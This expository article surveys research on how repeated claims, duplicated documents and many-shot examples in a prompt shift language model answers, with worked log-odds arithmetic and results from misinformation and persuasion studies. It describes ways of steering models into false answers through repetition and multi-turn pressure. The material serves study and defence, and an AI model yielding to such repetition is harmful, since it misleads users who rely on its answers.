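# How repetition and many examples in a prompt shift language model outputs

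## How a prompt changes what a language model says

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Everything in the prompt can affect the continuation, including the question, any accompanying documents, earlier turns of the conversation, and sentences that only repeat what the prompt already contains. A model's answers often change when a claim is repeated, even though repeating the same report adds no evidence, and they also change when the prompt contains many examples. This matters for safety because whoever writes the prompt decides how often a claim appears in it and how many examples it contains.

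Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, asked several models for the first name of the film character Rambo. Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B correctly answered John, but both switched to a wrong name when the researchers repeated a false statement several times before the question.

They then ran the test on four models, asking each one 1,000 trivia questions. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly and asked those again with a false statement in front, for instance that Alfred Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* (Stanley Kubrick did). The table shows the share of answers that were still correct.

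| Model | Question alone | Unrelated sentence first | False statement once | Twice | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.921 | 0.759 | 0.710 | 0.687 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.982 | 0.914 | 0.781 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.578 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.516 | 0.352 | 0.287 | 0.265 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.829 | 0.734 | 0.359 | 0.231 | 0.182 | 0.158 |

Most values in the first column are below 1 because a model does not always give the same answer twice. Adding an unrelated sentence lowers the score somewhat, so part of the drop comes from extra text of any kind. The rest depends on the false claim and how often it appears. For GPT-4o, the first copy of the claim lowered the score by 7 points, the second by 16, and the next eight by only 7 in total. The instruction also mattered. When it asked for a "true and exact" answer, GPT-4o still got 81% right after ten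 copies. All four models are now old, so these figures don't show how large the effect is in current models.

### Tokens, logits and the context window

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

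p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks the most probable token or samples one in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to pick the next token, until the answer is complete.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), a study of context that carries no evidence, uses the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" as a test item. If the logit of "Berlin" is 12 and that of "Munich" is 9 (all logits here are invented), "Berlin" is exp(12 − 9), or about 20, times as likely as "Munich", because dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum in the formula. The difference between the two logits is the logit gap, and its sign shows which answer is more likely. Putting the false sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich." in front can change the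 logits. If they become 11 for "Berlin" and 12 for "Munich", the gap changes sign and "Munich" becomes the more likely answer. If they become 11 and 10.5, the gap shrinks from 3 to 0.5 but the answer is still "Berlin", so an observer who saw only the answer would not notice the change.

For this reason, many experiments record logits or probabilities as well as answers. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built several of the question sets in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* only from items where the right answer and its false alternative are each a single token, so they could compare the two using one pair of logits. Each prompt consists of a question, up to 1,000 copies of a sentence such as '"Five" is true.', and the cue "Answer:". Some answers flipped after very few copies, some only after many, and some did not flip at any length they tried.

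A thousand copies of even a short sentence take up several thousand tokens, and they must fit in the context window, which is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at one time. The question, the documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output all share this window. Early models had room for a few pages, but current ones can take in whole books, which leaves far more space for repetition and examples.

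The prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model computes its logits. But a model can still pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Putting "The capital of France is Paris." before the unfinished sentence about Germany gives the model a pattern to continue, but no new information about Germany. Each worked example is called a shot. Few-shot prompts contain a handful, and many-shot prompts contain dozens to hundreds.

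### Log-odds and the weight of a report

To judge whether a model moves too far, one needs a scale on which evidence has a definite size. Probability is awkward for this, since a report that lifts a claim from 0.50 to 0.65 cannot lift another from 0.95 to 1.10. The log-odds of a claim with probability p are

ln( p / (1 − p) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.1 gives −2.2. The scale has no upper or lower end.

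Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for updating on evidence, becomes a simple addition on this scale:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln( P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false) )

The last term is the weight of the evidence. It compares how likely the report would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A report that is equally likely in both cases has a weight of ln 1, which is zero, however emphatic its wording.

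Suppose a claim starts at probability 0.5, which is log-odds 0, and one report supports it. The report's source is right 65% of the time, the reliability used throughout the experiments in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026). The source asserts the claim with probability 0.65 if it is true and 0.35 if it is false, so the report's weight is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.619. Adding this to the starting log-odds gives 0 + 0.619 = 0.619, which converts back to a probability of 0.65, as expected when the report is the only evidence.

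The same report always adds 0.619 to a claim's log-odds, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. A claim that starts at 0.25 has log-odds of −1.099, and the report raises them to −0.480, a probability of 0.38. A claim that starts at 0.99 rises only to about 0.995. A second, equally reliable report adds another 0.619 if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, given the truth. Starting from 0.5, two such reports bring the log-odds to 1.238 and the probability to about 0.78. *Split the Labor* (2026), which describes a method for combining sources, applies this rule and also lowers the log-odds when a source doesn't mention a claim that it would probably have mentioned if the claim were true.

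The logit gap between two answers equals the log-odds when those are the only possible answers. When there are more, the two measures differ because the log-odds compare one answer with all the others combined.

This scale gives a rough measure of the effect of repetition. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to six small open models and read the probability of each option from the logits of the option letters. They then inserted six lines that all asserted the same wrong option, with no speaker and no argument, and read the probabilities again. Of the answers that had been right, 66.5% became wrong, compared with 10.3% when the models were only told to double-check. Across all the flips in the study, the wrong option's average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.85, or from about −2.75 to about +1.73 in log-odds. Justifying a change of that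 size would take a little over seven independent reports, each 65% reliable.

The comparison is approximate because the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds, and because it includes only the answers that flipped. The models also had no information about how reliable the six lines were, so there is no exact correct response to compare with the observed one. Still, unsupported assertions moved these models about as far as a fair amount of real evidence should.

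### Copies, overlapping reports and worked examples

A long prompt can be repetitive in different ways, and they call for different responses.

The clearest case is a copy, which repeats an earlier report, word for word or in other words, and contains no new observation. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for near-duplicates and linked 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. This is a lower bound because their sample left out most of the archive, including the articles that would have matched many of the copies. In the pairs they labelled, both papers had usually printed the same agency story or belonged to the same owner. Wording was a poor guide to whether an article was a copy. Their detector, which compares short strings of words, caught 92% of reprints that had lost their credit line and last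 paragraphs, but none of the versions that a language model had rewritten. Someone who has already counted the original should give no extra weight to a copy, whether it is reprinted or reworded.

Other reports overlap without being copies. One clinical trial often leads to several papers, which all share any flaw in the trial, but the second may contain a result that the first left out. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how models weigh medical evidence, cites the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing such evidence, which advises linking all the reports of one trial and keeping the useful information in each. Dependent reports deserve some weight, but less than the same number of independent ones. In their test cases, Shao and colleagues use a single number to set how much the reports of one source share their errors, from 0, where the errors are unrelated,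 to 1, where the reports always agree.

Worked examples differ from both because they usually show what the output should look like and bear only indirectly on any fact. Suppose a prompt shows the input 2 with the output 4. The rule could be to double the number, square it or add two. Of these, only doubling also fits a second example with input 3 and output 6. Repeating the first example would not have eliminated any of them. A good reasoner should therefore respond to distinct examples, but less and less once the rule is clear. Hu and colleagues point out that the account of in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference relies on prompts with ever more independent examples, and does not directly cover one assertion repeated verbatim. Measured behaviour often follows a power law in the number of examples, which makes extrapolation possible.

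A wrong answer alone does not always show whether a prompt misled the model about a fact or gave it a pattern to continue. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) asks models for a country's capital after a sentence that names a false one. Some versions pad the prompt with the capitals of other countries, either correct or shuffled. The shuffled list makes no claim about the country in question, but it is a run of wrong answers in a regular format, so a model that answers wrongly after it may be continuing the pattern.

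### What counts as a model's belief

Researchers often write that a prompt changes a model's beliefs. In this literature, "belief" usually means something measurable, and using the word does not imply that a model has inner convictions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a stated belief as the model's response y to a question x, drawn from a probability distribution p(y | x). A belief shift is the change in that distribution when other material is added to the context. They measure beliefs by having the model choose between two opposed statements or give a rating from 0 to 100, and they add in a footnote that neither measure need match any belief inside the model.

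How easily a model appears to be swayed depends on the measure, though. Geng and colleagues also recorded which actions the models chose in tasks where each action implied a stance. After debates with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%. GPT-5 thus changed its stated position more than twice as often as Claude 4 Sonnet, although the two models changed their actions about equally often.

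The list of permitted answers also affects what a model says. Metales and colleagues showed models invented false claims about invented people, each in a single news report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of these claims when it could answer only True or False. With Unsure as a third option, it accepted 11% and answered Unsure for the rest. The 64% figure therefore partly reflects the answer options and not just the model's credulity.

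A wrong answer also doesn't show that a model has lost the right one. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) began with questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. They then pressed a false answer on it, over up to four turns of contradiction, insistence and appeals to authority, until it gave in. Finally, they asked the original question again, either with the whole conversation still in the context window or with the conversation cut down to the question and a neutral acknowledgement. Llama 3.2 3B, with the same weights each time, answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the whole conversation and in 42 of the same 46 with the shortened one. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable, so the result may be particular to Llama. Dutta and colleagues therefore speak of whether a fact is accessible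 under a given prompt, and hold that any claim about how the model represents the fact internally needs separate evidence.

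## What a repeated or overlapping report should be worth

In the earlier example, a claim starts at probability 0.5, and one report from a source that is right 65% of the time raises it to 0.65. Three reports with unrelated errors have a combined weight of 3 × 0.619 = 1.857, which raises the probability to 0.865. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability should stay at 0.65.

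This follows from the definition of weight. Once a reader has counted the first report, the weight of the next one is

ln( P(second report if the claim is true, given the first) / P(second report if the claim is false, given the first) )

A photocopier reproduces a false report as faithfully as a true one, so both probabilities are 1 and each copy after the first has zero weight. Someone who treated ten copies as independent reports would add 0.619 ten times and reach log-odds of 6.19, a probability of 0.998. That is odds of about 488 to 1, when the evidence supports only about 1.9 to 1.

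### Reports that share part of their error

Many reports fall between copies and independent reports. Their worth is easiest to work out when they estimate a number, because the error in the estimate can be split into parts.

Suppose several analysts estimate a company's revenue from the same set of accounts, and each estimate has an error variance (the average squared error) of 100. Mistakes in the accounts, which every analyst inherits, contribute 30 of this. Each analyst's own slips contribute the other 70. The correlation between two analysts' errors, written ρ, is the shared fraction, 30/100 = 0.3. Averaging three estimates cuts the slips to 70/3, or 23.3, but leaves the shared 30 untouched, for a total of 53.3. The average of n fully independent estimates would have a variance of 100/n, which equals 53.3 when n is 1.875. The three estimates are therefore worth 1.875 independent ones.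 In general, k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent reports. The rule goes back to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and it assumes errors that follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), with the same variance for every report and the same correlation for every pair. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives it from a model with one shared source, like the accounts above.

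| Number of reports | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.66 | 1 |
| No limit | no limit | 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1 |

The bottom row is 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, analysts are together worth at most 3.33 independent ones, however many there are, because rereading the accounts doesn't remove the mistakes in them. Clemen and Winkler called such upper bounds "remarkably low".

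It is harder to say how large ρ is in practice. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects figures from earlier studies. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly page sales from the same five facts, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Correlations between experts ran from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and from 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Broomell and Budescu conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. But these appear to be correlations between the experts' judgements, and the formula needs the correlation between their errors. Experts whose judgements all follow the truth closely will agree with one another even if their errors are unrelated, so using 0.9 as ρ could understate what a second expert adds.

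The formula is also inexact for reports that only assert or deny a claim. Shao and colleagues worked out the exact values for sources whose individual reports are each 65% reliable. When the correctness of one source's reports has a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports weigh as much as 1.702 independent ones, not the 1.875 that the formula gives. In their setup, the source holds a view, and each report passes it on with occasional mistakes. Three agreeing reports make it almost certain what that view is, but the view is right only about 75% of the time, and more reports can't improve on that. The three reports should therefore raise the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.74. Treating them as independent would raise it to 0.865. Counting the source once, as is commonly advised, would raise it to only 0.65, and is exactly right only when the source's reports always agree.

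Bara tested the theory on reports from a small language model. The model read short invented memos about a company's quarterly revenue, each a noisy guide to the true figure, and had to combine three numbers into a total. Bara then pooled the model's estimates as if they were independent and computed the range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained the true revenue for 94% of the companies with one estimate, but for only 26% with 32 estimates from the same memo. The number of estimates alone did not cause the drop. With 16 estimates, the figure was 40% when they all came from one memo and 93% when each came from a separate memo.

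Correcting for the shared memo helped a lot, but the ranges were still somewhat too narrow. Bara traced this mainly to the model's slips, which tended to recur each time it read the same memo (with a correlation of about 0.72). Adding that to the memo's own error raises ρ from 0.33 to about 0.81, which lowers the formula's ceiling from about three independent estimates to 1.2. Asking the same model repeatedly was therefore worth little more than asking it once. With this second correction, the ranges contained the truth 94% to 95% of the time. Bara decided to test the second correction only after the simpler one had fallen short, though he estimated the correlation from separate data. The experiment used one model and one kind of arithmetic task, so the 0.72 correlation may not hold for others.

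### Copies and independent reports can look identical

All of this assumes that the reader knows how the reports are related, which may not be clear from the reports themselves. Suppose two reports both assert a claim and each is 65% reliable. If the second is a copy, the right probability is 0.65. If the two are independent, their weights add and it is 0.775. The visible text can be the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the text must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. Bara proves that the larger of the two errors is never less than half the gap, here about 0.063, and that choosing an answer at random does not lower this bound on average. The proof already assumes the rule uses the reliability of each report, so knowing more about how trustworthy the sources are would not help. With ten reports, the gap runs from 0.65 to 0.998, and this minimum error grows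 to 0.17.

A reader who knows how common copying is can still give the answer that is best on average. Suppose half of all such pairs are copies. Copies always agree, while two independent reports of this kind agree only 54.5% of the time, so agreement raises the chance of copying from 50% to about 65%. Weighting the answers for copied and independent pairs by their chances gives a probability of 0.69. This is correct given the reader's uncertainty, although it is too high for every pair of copies and too low for every independent pair.

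Similar wording is another often useful clue that reports share a source, but it can fail badly. Bara also tested a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their written explanations and treated each group as one report. He gave it four reports at a time, drawn from either one memo or four, and replaced the explanations with stock text in either matching or differing vocabulary. Changing the vocabulary moved the average number of groups by 1.4, while going from one memo to four moved it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Even at the best similarity threshold, the program either merged or split about 85% of the pairs it should have left alone. Bara deliberately created the mismatch between wording and source, so the test doesn't show how often one occurs in ordinary text. It can happen there, though, as with the rewritten news reports that the detector of Metales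 and colleagues missed.

To decide how much weight a repeated or overlapping report deserves, the reader needs to know where the reports came from. If records show that the second newspaper took its story from the first and added nothing, the second should get no weight. If they show that two papers analysed the same clinical trial, the reader knows that the papers share some error but must still estimate how much, because the formula requires a value for ρ.

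Reports can share errors even when records show that they came from separate sources. Two surveys can sample the same unrepresentative population, and two sensors can pick up the same background noise. Sources that gain influence by appearing independent also have a motive to hide what they share. When engineers combine sensor readings whose dependence is unknown, they use cautious methods such as covariance intersection, which keeps the stated uncertainty wide enough for any possible correlation. These methods lose some information when the readings are independent.

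### When a repeat does carry information

Repetition adds no evidence only when a claim would have been just as likely to be repeated if it were false. This is true of a photocopier, but a person who decides what to pass on may be more likely to repeat a claim that is true.

Suppose an editor checks agency stories before reprinting them, and reprints 60% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones (the numbers are invented). Her reprint contains no new reporting, but her decision to run it has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, about two-thirds that of a fresh report from a source that is right 65% of the time. An editor who reprints everything adds no evidence. If ten editors each check the story separately and run it, their decisions add up like independent reports, but if nine run it because the first one did, only the first decision counts. Wide acceptance is therefore good evidence only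 to the extent that people accepted the claim for separate reasons.

Insistence can likewise be evidence for a claim, evidence against it, or neither. A witness who repeats her account firmly when challenged gives it some support if people who are right tend to hold firm more often than people who are mistaken. A salesman would praise his product ten times whether or not it was any good, so his tenth assertion adds no evidence. If someone insists mainly when the facts are against him, his insistence makes the claim less probable.

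Bara uses the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, to show that any number of reports produced solely from one body of evidence contain at most the information in that evidence. The witness's first answer may have conveyed only part of what she knows, and her firmness may convey more, but she can't convey more than she saw. Once a listener has learned that she is sure, further repeats are predictable and provide almost no further evidence.

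Bara points out that a language model asked only to paraphrase a report may also correct or supplement it from what it learned in training. The paraphrase then draws on a second source and deserves some weight of its own if that knowledge bears on the claim. His memos described fictional companies for this reason, since the model could have learned nothing about them.

The many copies in Hu and colleagues' prompts are a much simpler case, because the researchers would have pasted them in whether the sentence was true or false. A user who states something twice in an ordinary conversation may be signalling that it matters to them, and a model could reasonably consider that when deciding what to write about. But the repetition is little evidence of whether the statement is true.

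### How people handle overlapping reports

People often get this wrong even when they know exactly how the reports overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to guess how many items were in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each produced an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each of A's estimate and one other computer's.

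In one of the ten tasks, the true number was 10 and the four original estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the originals with simple arithmetic (doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives 9), so the best guess for both groups was the average of the originals, 7.75. Averaging the four displayed numbers would give A's estimate two and a half times its proper weight and produce 9.88. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

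Participants had studied a diagram of the setup, and they had to calculate some of the averages themselves before they could start. Even so, the two groups' guesses differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, in the direction that double-counting predicts. To measure its size, Enke and Zimmermann placed each guess on a scale where 0 means full correction for the overlap and 1 means averaging the displayed numbers. In symbols,

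guess = average of all four estimates + (3/8) × χ × (A's estimate − average of the other three)

where χ is the position on the scale. Seeing the overlapping numbers raised χ by 0.38 on average. The average hides a split, since most people were close to either 0 or 1. The guesses were not too high or too low overall, because A's estimate was as likely to err in one direction as in the other. They swung too far with whatever A happened to report.

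When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payments, participants took longer over the tasks but did no better, so laziness does not seem to explain the error. The error depended on how many numbers participants had to deal with and whether they noticed the overlap. It disappeared with only two computers and a single average, though in that version the average on the screen was already the right answer. Adding two messages built from the same two estimates brought the error back, raising χ by 0.34, even though the right answer was still on the screen. In another version, participants learned about both the overlapping and the separate setups and switched between them from task to task, which drew their attention to the difference and lowered χ by 0.25. Most people could evidently do the arithmetic once they saw that the problem called for it. These were abstract number puzzles, but Enke and Zimmermann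 also found signs of the same error when participants read real newspaper reports of overlapping economic forecasts.

Overlap is harder to notice when information travels through a group. If Ann tells Ben and Carl a rumour and both repeat it to Dora, Dora hears it twice and may not know that both reports came from Ann. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, built a mathematical model of people who fail to allow for such repetition, a failure they call persuasion bias. In their model, a person's influence on the group's opinion depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. Enke and Zimmermann report that experiments on learning in groups have often found this behaviour, though they also list several that fit it less well. Shao and colleagues cite persuasion bias, correlation neglect and the related illusion of consensus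 as human errors that motivate instructing language models to count each source once. The illusory truth effect is different, because it makes a statement seem truer simply for being familiar.

Double-counting can make useful information harmful. An ideal reasoner never expects an extra report to worsen their decisions, since they can always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that this isn't true of a person who treats an AI system's recommendation as independent of what they already know. For example, a doctor might read a patient's test results and then take advice from a system that relied on the same tests, counting them twice. If the overlap is small, the advice still helps. If it is moderate, advice from a weak system makes the doctor's decisions worse than no advice would, and only a more capable system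 adds enough new information to outweigh the double-counting. If the overlap is large, the best decisions in this model come from the doctor alone when the system is weak and from the system alone when it is strong, never from the doctor with advice.

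## What repeated claims do to answers and truth ratings

People may double-count reports they take as evidence, but repetition can also affect them when nobody offers it as evidence. They tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977 with college students, who rated the validity of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in later sessions and others appeared only once. The students gave the repeated statements higher ratings, whether true or false.

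In a typical experiment now, participants first read some statements, often rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a second set that includes some of the first. The statements are not obviously true or false. One example is the claim that orchids grow wild on every continent. The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is fluency, meaning that a statement is easier to process the second time and people take that ease as a sign of truth. More exposures strengthen the effect and a longer gap weakens it. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, cite later experiments in which a single earlier exposure made fake news seem more accurate, and others in which repetition made claims seem truer even though they contradicted what participants already knew.

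Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, measured the size of the effect in 1,000 UK residents, using a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). For each statement they compared r, its average rating from people who had not seen it before, with r′, its average rating from people who had. They then fitted a line:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

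The offset, which is the rise for a statement that new readers put exactly in the middle of the scale, was 0.26 points. The tilt was −0.15, so statements with high ratings gained less. On this line, a statement that new readers rate at 2 gains about half a point from earlier exposure, and one they rate at 5 gains almost nothing.

### The first test on a language model

Griffin and colleagues ran the same experiment on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired. They simulated 1,000 participants, and for each one they first prompted the model to rate 32 statements. The model keeps no memory between prompts, so they began the second prompt with those statements and the model's ratings. They then asked it to rate a second set of 32 statements, half of which came from the first.

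The people and the model both rated statements for truth, interest, importance and sentiment (how sad or cheerful a statement is). Comparing the four scales helps show whether repetition raises truth ratings in particular or ratings in general. Familiarity can make people rate things higher in general, which is the mere exposure effect that Robert Zajonc described in 1968. A language model might likewise pick higher numbers for any text already in its prompt, in which case its ratings would rise on all four scales.

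GPT-3's truth ratings rose by 0.54 points at the midpoint, about twice as much as people's did. None of the other three ratings changed significantly in people or in the model. The truth effect disappeared in both people and the model when the first phase had already asked about truth. The model may simply have repeated its earlier truth rating, which was included in the second prompt.

GPT-3's average ratings match people's, but the two can differ greatly on individual statements. GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the top rating of 6.0, while people gave it 2.0.

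### Repeated posts in a simulated news feed

Bouleimen and colleagues studied the question again with four newer but small models, because researchers now use such models to simulate people on social media. They reused the 100 statements from the GPT-3 experiment, which are not available online. By their count, 65 are false, 25 are true and 10 are matters of opinion.

The experiment has two phases in one conversation. In the first, the prompt tells the model that it is a Twitter user and shows it five feeds of four tweets each. For each tweet, the model reshares it, comments on it or does nothing. One statement appears in all five feeds, and the other 15 tweets appear once each. In the second phase, the model rates the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 on one of the four scales. Every statement was repeated in some runs and new in others, so ratings of the same statement could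 be compared between the two conditions. Ten sets of filler tweets per statement and three reruns of each gave 336,000 ratings in total.

Bouleimen and colleagues first fitted the same kind of line as in the GPT-3 study separately for each model and scale, with 4 as the midpoint. Separate lines can't show whether truth ratings rose significantly more than importance ratings, so they also fitted one regression to all the ratings together. This regression estimates the effect of repetition for each combination of model and scale and allows for differences between statements and between feeds. The table gives its estimates of how many points repetition added.

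| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |

Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, which Bouleimen and colleagues interpret as an illusory truth effect. Qwen's truth ratings rose just as much, but its importance ratings rose more, so mere exposure describes the result better. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, which fits neither account. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting. Bouleimen and colleagues call this mild scepticism or habituation. Habituation seems the better word, since a repeated tweet can become less interesting without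 becoming less believable.

Whether Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its importance ratings depends on how one compares the scales. For a statement at the midpoint, the separate fitted lines show importance rising as much as truth, by 0.88 and 0.87 points in one of the two settings. The gap in the table appears only in the average over all statements. Statements with high ratings rise less, and the fitted lines suggest that Gemma's ratings of new statements averaged about 4.5 for importance and 3.8 for truth. Part of the gap therefore arises because importance ratings started higher. Truth rose more than interest and sentiment by either method.

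The smallest differences in the table are also less certain than the significance tests suggest. When Bouleimen and colleagues reran a prompt, the models gave nearly identical ratings, and changing the temperature (a setting for how random the choice of tokens is) made almost no difference. But the large regression appears to treat the reruns as separate observations, the kind of double-counting described in the previous section. The separate lines avoid this by using one average per statement. They show Llama's truth ratings rising by about a quarter of a point at the midpoint, but only one of its three apparent falls, the one in sentiment, is significant. The rises of about a point in Gemma and Qwen are large enough to hold in both analyses.

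The design compares five appearances of a claim with none, so it can't separate the effect of seeing a claim once from the effect of seeing it again. The model's own reactions also stay in the conversation. In Bouleimen and colleagues' sample transcript, the model reshares the repeated claim twice before rating it "possibly true", so the rating may partly reflect consistency with its earlier behaviour. Differences between the feeds in which claims appeared accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings and differences between statements for 24%, while repetition, scale and model together accounted for 6%.

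### Repetition against a better source

Ratings show how a model grades a claim on its own. In practice, a model often has to choose between documents that disagree, for instance when a search system puts several in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied this choice in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

They wrote pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. The two tables in a pair differ in one fact, such as a person's nationality, and both versions are equally plausible. The prompt asks for that fact and offers the two versions as A and B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability of each letter, first with no sources named and then with a source above each table. The change in A's probability measures how much the sources matter:

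source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

The models received the tables in every order, so that any bias towards the first or last one would cancel out. Most models favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

Schuster and colleagues then gave the weakest kind of source, social media users, an advantage in numbers over a government body that supported the other version. They tested three arrangements. The results table shows how far each one moved the preference, compared with a prompt in which each version had one supporting table.

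| Support for the social media version | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 |

A second user counts as extra evidence unless they copied the first, but naming one barely moved the models, which still preferred the government's version. Printing the table a second time made them prefer the social media version. This happened even when both copies came from the same user, so that the second added no evidence, and the effect was nearly as large as when the second copy came from another user. For a model that starts undecided, a 30-point shift would raise a claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.80, slightly more than two independent reports should if each is 65% reliable.

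Models usually preferred two copies of a table with no source to a single table from a named source, although they preferred the named source when each table appeared once. Repetition had a larger effect when neither table had a source, so naming a source partly offset it.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The models' preference for the better source recovered somewhat, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

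Training worked better. They took Gemma-3-4B, kept one copy of it unchanged as a teacher and adjusted a second copy, the student, to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student for answering differently when a table appears twice. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government bodies and social media users. With training and a reminder to consider the sources, the effect of repetition in the contest between the two fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

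The training may overcorrect in some cases. It also made the model react less to two identical tables from two different users, which is wrong if each user had checked the facts. Removing duplicates before they reach the prompt would also have solved the problem in this experiment, but Schuster and colleagues point out that real collections are harder to clean and that deleting repeats without regard to their source could discard real agreement.

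### Misinformation across several turns

A user can also repeat a false claim turn after turn. *The Earth is Flat because* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset called Farm to study whether misinformation changes a model's answers over a conversation. The persuasive messages repeated the claim or appealed to logic, credibility or emotion. In response, models came to assert false claims, such as that the Earth is flat.

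Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, rebuilt the procedure and ran it on six models. GPT-4o wrote the misleading messages, up to four per conversation. After each message, the researchers asked the model the original yes-or-no question outside the conversation, so that the check couldn't influence later turns, and recorded which answer was more probable. This check also detects when a model politely rejects the false claim in conversation but gives the wrong answer when asked directly.

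The robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of answers that changed from right to wrong within the four turns. On general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0, Llama 3.3-70B scored 45.3 and Llama 3.2-3B scored 4.3. On medical questions, the same models scored 42.9, 12.7 and 1.5. Larger models did not always score higher. Averaged over three sets of questions, Qwen 2.5-7B did better than the 72-billion-parameter model from the same family.

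These scores average over all four kinds of message, so they don't show how much repetition contributed. In Llama 3.2-3B, the weakest model, 82.5% of the changes came right after the first message, which suggests that later messages had little effect. GPT-4o-mini took much longer to change, and for a model like that the buildup of messages could matter more.

Wording and social framing also changed the results, even with the same number of messages. When GPT-4o rewrote the messages in a polite tone, Llama 3.2-3B's robustness on general knowledge rose from 4.3 to 23.5. A note attributing the information to a supervisor lowered Llama 3.3-70B's score from 45.3 to 31.6, but raised Mistral 7B's from 8.9 to 27.4.

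### Pressure without a claim

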